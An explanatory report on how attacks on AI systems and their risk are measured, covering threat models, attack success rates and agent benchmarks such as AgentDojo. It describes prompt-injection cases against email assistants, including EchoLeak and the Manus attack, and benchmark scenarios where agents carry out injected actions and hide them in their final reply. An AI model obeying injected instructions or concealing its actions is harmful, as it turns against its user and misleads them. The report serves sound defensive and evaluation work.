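# Measuring attacks on AI systems and estimating the risk they pose

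## What are threats, attacks and risks to an AI system?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it act against the wishes of the people who run or use it, or to extract something they meant to keep private. Criminals can also use an AI system against other people, for instance by having it write fraudulent emails. Research on measuring both borrows from computer security, which has long catalogued software weaknesses, and from statistics, because AI systems do not behave the same way every time. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation for the United States, states that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or code, come without clear guarantees of behaviour, so one can describe their outputs only in terms of probability. It also found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems carry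 out attack or defence tasks.

Most of the systems in this report are built on a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers or continues the text it receives (the prompt). A chatbot only replies with text. In an agent, software around the model turns its output into actions, such as opening a web page or running a program, and includes the results in the model's next prompt.

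An email assistant of this second sort might read an office worker's incoming mail, summarise it, send replies on her behalf and open files in her company's folders. Anyone who knows her address can send text that the assistant will read. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests a similar assistant, which reads and sends mail and has standing instructions to send without asking the user first whenever sending seems appropriate. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email.

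### Five words that are easy to confuse

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could damage an organisation, its property or people through an information system. For the email assistant, a stranger who wants the company's payroll file and can send an email is a threat. The glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat could exploit. The assistant's vulnerability is its tendency to follow instructions it finds inside messages. The stranger's email is the *attack*. If the payroll file leaves the company and somebody uses it for fraud, the resulting loss is the *harm*. *Risk* combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, as in most of the glossary's definitions of the term.

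Usage is looser than this suggests, even within NIST. One definition in NIST's *attack* entry covers any malicious activity that attempts to steal, disrupt or destroy, while an older one covers only a threat that has become real. Measuring a success rate requires the broader definition, because if only successful attempts counted as attacks, the rate would always be 100%.

A severe vulnerability may not cause any harm. Harm also requires someone able to exploit the weakness and a way to reach it, as IEEE's *Vulnerability* page explains. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how one email from outside the company could make Copilot send confidential data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3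 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score estimates how often attackers would exploit the flaw. Microsoft then fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Conversely, an attack that almost never works can still do a great deal of damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hidden instruction fools the email assistant once in 100,000 messages, and that criminals send 50 million such messages to people who use it. They can expect about 500 successes. An attack that works nine times in ten gives them none if the only person who knows about it is a researcher who reports it to the maker. Sending 50 million messages is plausible because email costs almost nothing to send. Attackers have already sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Google's spam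 filter, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025).

### The main kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, such as an employee who coaxes the email assistant into drafting a blackmail letter. Some jailbreaks use role play or rare languages, and others use an automated search for a string of characters that happens to work. NIST classifies the purpose of these attacks as "misuse enablement", a category it added for generative AI alongside the older aims of disrupting a system, corrupting its output and breaching privacy.

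In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, aiming to turn the agent against its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a typical case with three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of that source and doesn't need direct access to the agent. According to NIST, the underlying problem is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, much as in the decades-old flaw that lets attackers insert commands into a database query. An injected instruction could make an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker, or send the same malicious email to everyone in the user's contacts. In many cases, the attack harms the user, who did nothing unusual.

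In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, so the model has a weakness before anyone prompts it. NIST considers such attacks difficult to carry out in practice because they require some control over training, but it documents several. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users had poisoned it through conversation. Outsiders could poison both Tay and the Gmail spam filter because they kept learning from new material after release. An email assistant that adjusted itself to each message it received would be vulnerable in the same way. Models that learn from the open web are also vulnerable because an attacker can buy an expired domain listed in a training dataset and change its content.

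Extraction attacks obtain private data: passages from the training material, documents the system can open, the developer's confidential instructions, or facts about how the model was built. NIST reviews research in which certain models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, though they sometimes attributed the data to the wrong owner. In other experiments, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the confidential instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. Because extraction is a goal and indirect prompt injection is a method, one incident can involve both, as the Copilot flaw did, and a count of incidents by type can include it twice.

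The last kind has a victim outside the AI system. Attackers use AI to find flaws in other people's software, write code that exploits them, and deceive people. The National Academies expect this to favour attackers in the near term, because these jobs are easier to compress into fewer, faster steps than the defender's work of monitoring, checking alerts and coordinating repairs. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), co-author Nadya Bliss says that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker. In one early case, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026), Google's Threat Intelligence Group found a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw still unknown to the software's maker) and argued that it was the first one developed with AI.

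### Target or instrument

The remit of the National Academies study treated how AI can help people exploit weaknesses and what consequences follow from weaknesses in AI systems themselves as separate questions. The two call for different tests. When the email assistant is the target, testers attack it and count how often the attacks succeed. When the attacker uses an AI system as a tool, the victim may not own any AI. Testers then use a capability benchmark, which measures how well the system performs attack tasks itself, and try to estimate the uplift, which is the change in an attacker's chance of success, volume of attacks or damage caused that comes from using AI. Uplift is much harder to establish than benchmark performance because testers need some idea of what the attacker would have managed without AI.

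In some attacks, the AI system is both a target and an instrument. In a jailbreak, the model is the target during the conversation and may be an instrument afterwards. A jailbreak can succeed and still give the attacker no uplift, if the answer is wrong or a search engine would have supplied it. An email assistant is target and instrument at the same time if an injected message takes it over and makes it send the same message to the user's colleagues.

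### The chance of success and the expected harm

Suppose the stranger sends his email to the assistant. The chance that he gets the payroll file is an attack success probability. It has a definite value only under a threat model, a description of who attacks, with what goals, knowledge, access and budget, and what counts as success. The company's finance director will instead ask how much such emails will cost in a year. That is the expected annual harm, the average yearly loss calculated from how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage each success does.

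The chance that an attack succeeds can fall while the number of successful attacks rises. If a new filter halves the chance of success but attackers send four times as many messages, successes double. The developer can then truthfully report a lower success rate in a year when its customers lose more money.

The frequency of an attack is often unknown. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. This shows that criminals attempt the attack in the email example, but not how often. Google searched for injected instructions on the public web, using a repository that captures two to three billion pages a month and leaves out most social media. In the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI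 Agents Browsing the Web*, its researchers attribute most of what they found to individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and they report a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. That rise is relative, so it would be the same whether the count had gone from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Counting pages with planted instructions also doesn't show how many agents read them.

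### Estimates and the thing estimated

Both quantities rest on the idea of a probability distribution, a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. A language model computes such a distribution for the next fragment of text and usually draws from it at random, so the same email may succeed against the assistant on one attempt and fail on the next. The per-attempt success probability is the chance that a single attempt at a particular goal succeeds. Damage also has a distribution. Suppose, again with invented figures, that of 100 successful attacks on the assistant, 90 cost nothing, nine cost $1,000 each and one costs $500,000. The average is $5,090 per successful attack, nearly all of it from the single worst case, and no attack costs that amount. "Expected" harm is this kind of average, so it doesn't predict the harm in any particular year.

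Testers cannot observe the true attack success probability, which statisticians call the estimand, so they estimate it from a sample of the goals that attackers within the threat model might have. In an invented example, testers write 200 attack goals for the email assistant, such as forwarding the payroll file or deleting a meeting, try each one, and find that 14 succeed. Their estimate is the observed share, 7 per cent, which is called the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because an ASR is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. A tester who tries every goal many times, and counts it as achieved if any try works, will report a higher ASR for the same assistant than one who tries each goal once.

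They explain the gap between estimate and estimand with an imaginary clinical trial, in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 per cent on the standard one. The result is indisputable for those patients, but a doctor cares about the next patient and has to infer from the trial how patients in general would fare. That inference can fail through bad luck in who enrolled, or because survival was a poor measure of what makes a treatment better. A larger trial reduces only the first problem. Similarly, for the email assistant, 20,000 goals that no real criminal would pursue are no better a guide to crime than 200 such goals.

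### What red teaming proves

Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, began in AI mostly as a way to learn what can go wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much of it as an "existence proof", valuable for the examples it finds and for revealing problems that nobody had thought to look for. One successful attack is enough for that purpose, and it can show that a flaw is worth fixing even if nobody has measured how often the attack works. When Salt Labs attacked the agent Manus through a connected Gmail account, Manus detected the first hidden instruction and warned its owner. TechRadar reports that the researchers tried other approaches until a disguised instruction ran before the warning came, and that the maker has since patched the flaw.

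A list of such successes is a poor basis for estimating how often attacks succeed, because it usually leaves out the failures. The testers also chose attacks they expected to work and kept going until some did, so the list is not a representative sample of the attacks criminals send. Even a full log of attempts would not show how many strangers will write to the assistant next year or what is in the files it can open. A red team that finds no successful attacks has shown even less. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to attackers with more time, resources or luck, and that each result holds only for the moment of the test, since new attacks appear and models change.

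## What must a threat model state before attacks can be counted?

Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts. The success criteria, *s*, assign 1 to every outcome that achieves the attacker's goal and 0 to all others. The distribution *D* gives the probability of each goal an attacker might have, so common goals weigh more than rare ones. The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's resources, information, and any limits on what the attacker can do.

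These three parts give the attack success probability, written α, an exact meaning. Draw a goal *g* at random from *D*, let an attacker pursue it under *C*, and apply *s* to what happens:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{g \sim D}[\,s(\text{outcome}, g) = 1\,] \quad \text{under conditions } C$$

Chouldechova and colleagues wrote the definition for jailbreaks, where the goal is a harmful request and the outcome is the model's reply. They expect it to apply to other kinds of red teaming. For an agent, the outcome has to include what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

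### A threat model for the email assistant

Here is one for the stranger who writes to the email assistant. Every number in it is invented.

- *s*, the success criteria: the assistant carries out the attacker's goal within a day of receiving one of his messages, and the user did not approve the action. Sending out a payroll file with at least one employee's bank details counts. Attaching the file to a draft that stays unsent does not. A goal counts as achieved if any of his messages works.
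- *D*, the goals: 50 per cent of attackers want to steal a document, 30 per cent want the assistant to send a fraudulent payment request in the user's name, 15 per cent want it to pass a malicious message to her contacts, and 5 per cent want it to delete mail or meetings.
- *C*, the conditions: the attacker is an outsider who knows the user's address and which product she uses. He cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or the developer's confidential instructions. He has his own subscription to the same product, on which he can rehearse, plus $500, two weeks and no research training. He can send her five messages and rewrite each one in the light of the last. The assistant runs on default settings with the maker's filter switched on, and the user has told it to send mail without asking her.

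A threat model should state the system's settings because changing them can change the result. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the developer's instructions and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, as part of the system under test.

α depends as much on the weights in *D* as on anything about the assistant. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 4 per cent for theft, 10 per cent for payment requests, 2 per cent for spreading a message and 20 per cent for deletion (all invented figures). Then α is 0.50 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 6.3 per cent. If the shares for theft and deletion were swapped, so that half of all attackers wanted to delete things, the same assistant would have an α of 13.5 per cent. A tester who wrote 50 goals of each type, for balance, would be weighting the types equally and estimating a third quantity, 9 per cent.

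### Four levels, from a worry to a percentage

Chouldechova and colleagues place the threat model between the vague aim that prompts a test and the procedure that testers run. The email example has these levels:

| Level | In the email example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether strangers can turn the assistant against its user |
| Threat model | *s*, *D* and *C* as written above |
| Test protocol | 200 written goals, one attack email for each, and a program that checks the outbox |
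| Observed rate | 14 goals achieved out of 200, or 7 per cent |

Mistakes can occur at each step down the table. Between the goal and the threat model, the danger is that a definition is precise but describes the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A more realistic example for the email assistant would be counting every outgoing message that mentions the payroll file, including one in which the assistant refuses to send the file.

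A protocol can depart from the threat model it is meant to test. The protocol in the table sends one email per goal, although *C* allows five, so it will tend to underestimate α. The 200 goals may not follow the proportions in *D*. The program that checks the outbox is a judge, which stands in for *s* and can make mistakes. Running the test then adds random variation to the result.

### When two success rates can be compared

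If one assistant has a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 7 per cent and a rival has one of 3 per cent, a buyer will want to know whether the rival is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify the comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the probabilities underlying the two ASRs to be the same kind of quantity, so that comparing them would answer the buyer's question if both were known exactly. Measurement validity requires each ASR to be a sound measurement of its underlying probability.

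Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with their imaginary clinical trial. Suppose the researchers had compared survival after two years on the new treatment with survival after three years on the standard one. Everyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so the shorter period makes the new treatment look better, however many patients enrol. A medical journal would reject this comparison, but they find the equivalent in published jailbreak research, where one method had 392 attempts at each goal and the method it was compared with had one.

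A test can meet the first condition and fail the second. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues (2024) had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the prompts' reported success rates ranged from 31 to 52 per cent, depending on the model. Some prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and others asked how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly comply with it, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such questions may be safe, so the high rates are weak evidence of danger.

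Comparing attacks under the same threat model can change published conclusions. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) did this for jailbreaks and found lower success rates against modern safety-trained models than earlier work had reported. They also found that automated searches over fragments of text clearly outperformed newer attacks that rely on a language model. Readers can rarely make such corrections. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously, and that recalculating it afterwards is often infeasible without detailed logs.

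### What belongs in the conditions

An attacker who picks the best available method can ignore any access, knowledge or money that doesn't help, so having more of these never lowers the chance of success. But the measured attack success rate (ASR) can fall if testers use the extra access for a worse method.

Attackers can have different degrees of access to a system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a white-box attacker as one who has the model's weights, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would shift the output. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs. Some see the scores that the model gives to each possible output, and others see only the final text. The stranger in the email example sees even less, because he learns something only if the user's assistant writes back. Each step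 from text to scores to weights can raise α, though the last step may add little for current language models. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on these models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that use weights from their definition because these need a different set-up.

Researchers define "white-box" and "black-box" attackers differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls for more precise threat models, and on a poster about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues compare other researchers' definitions. These differ on whether a white-box attacker knows the training data. One black-box attacker has no substitute data to practise on, while another has ready-made models trained for the same task. A threat model should therefore list what the attacker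 has and use the label only as shorthand.

Knowledge of the defences raises α because an attacker who knows what a filter looks for can write a message that avoids it. α also depends on whether the attacker develops his method on the target itself (a direct attack) or on another system before trying it on the target (a transferred attack). In a transferred attack, α tends to be lower the more the two systems differ. The stranger's own subscription lets him rehearse on the same product, but not on the user's mailbox or with her settings.

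Allowing more attempts also raises α, by an amount that depends on how success varies between goals. But using the extra attempts can backfire. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* points out that queries flagged as bad by a security system hurt the attacker more than queries that pass, because they can lead to slower service or a suspended account. Existing attacks sent many flagged queries. The paper's redesigned attacks reduced that number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often needed many more queries overall. If the email assistant's maker blocks a sender after one suspicious message, an attacker allowed five messages may do little better than an attacker allowed one.

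Money buys computing time and labour, usually with diminishing returns. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System (2025)* varied how many candidate changes an attack tried at each step of its search. Trying more made the attack more effective, but beyond a certain point the gains shrank. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, argue that evaluations should also count the time an attack spends computing on the attacker's own machine, and report that some attacks can then reach notably higher success rates. Few papers report attackers' costs in dollars. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on attacks against machine learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none of the cost measurements included human effort.

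Skill makes each attempt more likely to work and can replace computing power. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their expertise in the field. A threat model that limits queries but not working hours would not account for the time the winners spent.

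Finally, a threat model must state whether the attacker adapts his method to the particular defence. Adapting raises α, sometimes enormously. Nasr and colleagues report success rates above 90 per cent against most of 12 published defences, though the original papers for most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

### The strongest attacker or the likeliest

Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker *C* should describe. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, such as a picture with slightly changed pixels. They assume the attacker knows the defence completely, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system must stay secure even when its enemies know its design. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it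 is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. The email assistant's confidential instructions would be a poor secret by this standard, because extraction attacks work well on some models.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will withstand one with less, whereas a defence that works against attackers who don't know about it may fail once somebody studies it. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and they consider tests against non-adaptive attacks of very limited use.

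The choice of attacker changes the quantity being estimated. Let *p*(*g*, *a*) be the chance that attack *a* achieves goal *g*. The worst-case probability takes the best attack that *C* permits for each goal and averages over goals, while the realistic one averages over the attacks that people send, whose distribution is *Q*:

$$\alpha_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\left[\max_{a \in C} p(g,a)\right] \qquad \alpha_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D,\; a \sim Q}\left[p(g,a)\right]$$

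Testers can estimate an average from a few hundred samples if they know what to sample from. But they have to search for a maximum, and the search can miss the strongest attack. A worst-case test therefore tends to give a figure below the true worst case, however hard the testers try.

Apruzzese and colleagues start from *Q*. At the 2022 seminar where their project began, people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not classify some 9,000 web pages with confidence in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the remainder and found decades-old tricks. They attribute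 this to cost, since a criminal will choose the cheapest method that works.

They also argue that researchers tend to attack a model, whereas criminals face a whole system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones stop most mass attacks before they reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. Spammers don't get the verdict immediately, so they may never learn which layer caught them. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* supports the general point. Published attacks on image classifiers had reported success rates of over 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but they were less effective against commercial cloud services, which the paper attributes to common mistakes in the research.

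This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector was uncertain about, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely. Victims may also fail to recognise a sophisticated attack, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients. The finding is less reassuring for language models, because criminals can attack them without gradients. Nasr and colleagues observe that people routinely find jailbreaks through creative trial and error where automated methods fail.

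The two camps disagree more about the value of a partial defence than about method. Carlini and colleagues accept that protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders requires a very different test from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. They also note that real adversaries may have little financial reason to fool such cars. But Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

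In an invented example, 9,990 people each send the email assistant one message copied from the internet in a year, and ten experts each send one they wrote themselves. The copied messages work 2 per cent of the time and the experts' messages work 90 per cent of the time, so the expected number of successes is about 209. Applying the experts' rate to everyone would give 9,000. A filter that stopped all the copied messages but none of the experts' would prevent about 200 of the 209 successes, even though it would fail a worst-case test.

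The finance director's estimate of next year's losses should assume a realistic attacker as of a stated date, because if one of the experts publishes his method and everybody copies it, the expected number rises to 9,000 without any change to the assistant. The worst-case attacker suits a maker who wants to know whether a defence will survive once people study it, or a buyer weighing a claim that a product is secure. Carlini and colleagues add that assuming a worst-case attacker can also help find rare faults, even where no criminals are involved. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas somebody deliberately looking for it may find it.

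### What the catalogues supply

The list of possible attacks can start from NIST's report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index gives each type of attack a code and lists it under every goal it can serve. Indirect prompt injection, for example, appears under disrupting a system, corrupting its output and breaching privacy. The index is a useful check on *D* for the email assistant, because the version above leaves out attackers who only want to make the assistant unusable.

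Vassilev and colleagues recommend white-box attacks mainly for testing a system against the worst case and for evaluating defences, and they consider black-box attacks the most practical. They don't set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS that is closer to the daily work of security teams. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as covering attackers' tactics and techniques, measures against them, and case studies, with new releases every month. Users can filter techniques by maturity, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. Techniques are "feasible" if they have worked in a research setting. A technique's maturity therefore doesn't show how common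 it is.

Neither catalogue gives the frequencies that *D* and *Q* require, and counting entries is no substitute. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and the training company EC-Council more recently put the number at 57. Attacks may have increased, but MITRE had also made it easier to submit cases and had run a project with 16 companies to expand the catalogue. Not all the cases are crimes, either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks (2023)* reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, drawn mainly from ATLAS, and includes a category for attacks that academics carried out without malice, some of them against working commercial systems. It was unclear who else would want to carry out these attacks.

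Frequencies have to come from incident records, monitoring and surveys. *Machine Learning Security in Industry (2022)* surveyed people who build or run AI systems and claims to give the first published estimate of real security incidents that the media had not covered. Even an anonymous survey can count only attacks that somebody noticed. If an email assistant sends the payroll file to a stranger and the user never checks her sent folder, she will honestly report no incidents.

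## How are realistic attack benchmarks built?

A benchmark is a test protocol packaged so that other people can run it on other systems and compare the results. To build one for an agent such as the email assistant, researchers have to choose the agent's environment, its legitimate task, the attacker's goal, the attack's entry point, the source of the attacks, a check for whether an attack succeeded, and a way to tell whether the agent is still useful. Together, these choices amount to a threat model, even if the researchers don't write it down.

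In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues made all seven choices for agents that face indirect prompt injection. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs it on 13 models from six providers.

### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace (email, calendar and file storage), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment is a program that holds records, such as an inbox, which the agent reads and changes with tools. The four environments have 74 tools in total, 24 of them in the office workspace. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote some of the records by hand and inspected others that language models had drafted. No real money or mail is involved, so testers can let an attack run to the end.

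The 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as counting a day's appointments or paying a bill described in a file. Some take as many as 18 tool calls. The 27 attacker's goals take between one and twenty steps, and range from sending a generic email to passing on a login code. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
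|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Online bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Pairing produces many cases with little work, but the 629 cases contain only 27 different goals. It also determines how much each environment counts towards the average. The office workspace supplies 38 per cent of the cases because it has the most user tasks, so its share doesn't reflect how often attackers target office software. Anyone interested in a particular goal distribution *D* would have to reweight the results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives AgentDojo's total as more than 900 combinations, rather than 629.

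Testers insert the attack through placeholders in items that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helps testers put the attack where the agent will read it. An AgentDojo attack success rate (ASR) therefore measures how often attacks succeed when the agent reads them. If the real email assistant opened only half of the stranger's messages, the stranger's success rate per message sent would be roughly half as high.

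An attack's exact position also affects how often it succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks near the end of a tool's output worked best, with average success rates of up to 70 per cent against GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they studied most closely. The rate was 92 per cent in the Slack environment, perhaps because the attacker controls a large part of what the agent reads there.

The original attacks are short templates into which a program inserts the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues used them to test whether it helps an attacker to know the names of the user and the model. The attacks succeeded in 45.8 per cent of cases when they included neither name and 47.7 per cent when they included both correctly. Naming the wrong user cut the rate to 23.2 per cent, so an attacker who isn't sure of the user's name does better to leave it out.

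AgentDojo's attack templates were not intended to be permanent. A defence that stops only a known attack is easy to build, so AgentDojo lets researchers add their own adaptive attacks. An AgentDojo score therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers used.

Small programs check whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the environment after the run for the payment or the email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using language models as judges because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. But someone has to write an exact check by hand for every goal, which makes the benchmark slow to extend.

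### Usefulness beside security

Suppose the maker of the email assistant replaced it with a program that answers every request with an apology. No attack on it would succeed, because it takes no other action. Its ASR on AgentDojo would be 0 out of 629, a perfect score, but it would complete none of the 97 user tasks.

AgentDojo therefore has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted ASR is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes also report the complement of utility under attack as an "untargeted" ASR, which suits an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working. The apology program would score zero on the three main measures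 and have an untargeted ASR of 100 per cent.

Real defences pose a milder version of the problem. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that stops the agent when a tool's output looks like an injection, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent became significantly less useful. They also tested a defence that made the agent choose its tools before reading anything untrusted, so an agent summarising email could not send any. This lowered the ASR to 7.5 per cent and did little harm to ordinary work.

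That good result depends partly on the choice of user tasks. Many AgentDojo tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goals often require writing or sending. The defence cannot help in the 17 per cent of test cases where the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. If more of the tasks had involved answering mail, the defence would have looked worse.

A weak model can also seem secure because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker ones often accepted the attacker's instruction but failed to carry it out. In one travel task, the attacker's goal required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. This attack never succeeded, often because the agent did only one of the two. AgentDojo can test for incompetence by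 giving the agent the attacker's goal as if it were the user's request. If the agent fails even then, its failure to carry out the goal under attack is not evidence that it is secure.

*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, measures usefulness less thoroughly. Of its 130 scenarios, 80 contain attacks and only 10 contain changes that the network's owner has approved and the agent should make. One mistake on those 10 moves a model's usefulness score by ten percentage points. Three of the defences ran only on the attack scenarios, where blocking every change would have earned a perfect score.

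Rules about usefulness can also change what counts as a successful attack. Nasr and colleagues ran a human competition on AgentDojo in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, but their automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The competition's rule suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but it excludes an attack that gets the payroll file and ruins the summary the user asked for.

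For chatbots, the equivalent measure is the refusal rate on harmless requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports it in the system card (a document of test results) for Claude Fable 5.1. The bare model refused no harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, while the version in Anthropic's consumer app, which has extra instructions, refused 0.45 per cent. On risky questions in the same area, 99.3 per cent of the bare model's replies were harmless, compared with 100 per cent of the app version's. Both differences are under one percentage point but larger than the reported margins of error. Together they give some idea of how many more harmless questions the app version refuses in return for safer replies to risky ones.

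### What later benchmarks changed

Most of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo have nothing to do with the user's task. An agent that is counting appointments has no reason to send anyone a login code, so it might notice that something is wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead tamper with the task itself, for instance by planting a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel.

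*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) is a benchmark of such tampering. Within each case, the task, the attacker, the place where the attack enters and the harmful outcome stay fixed, and only the planted text varies. Differences in success between attacks on the same case therefore come from the wording or chance. The benchmark has 1,343 attacks that each rely on a single type of reason, plus one attack per case that combines several types. A program checks exact details such as recipients and amounts. Where an outcome needs interpretation, a language model judges only the relevant field, which makes an injection less likely to influence the judgment.

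*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses attack goals close to the user's task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The paper's 41 scenarios cover agents that call tools, coding agents, and agents that operate a screen and mouse.

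In most scenarios, they also count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action and gives a final reply that doesn't reveal it, because users usually see only that reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about 53 per cent of those, which gives an ASR of 8.5 per cent. Without the concealment rule, the reported rate would have been nearly twice as high. The rule suits attacks that fail if the user notices them, such as a deadline trick, but not attacks such as stealing a payroll file, where the harm is done even if the user finds out.

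Other builders have tried to make the test setting more realistic. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan collected 85 records of real agents at work, inserted an attack into each, and let the model under test continue from there. This preserves the messy details of real work, but a different model took the earlier steps, and replaying them can produce unexpected behaviour, according to the report. The builders also required each entry point to accept text of any length, which many real ones do not.

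PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks. The attacks are modelled on ones that the company's researchers have found in real products. ASRs ranged from 2.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 10.0 per cent. PromptArmor has a reason to favour attacks that work, because it sells protection against them and advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates on leading models. The figures are therefore better for comparing models on those attacks than for estimating how often agents fail in offices.

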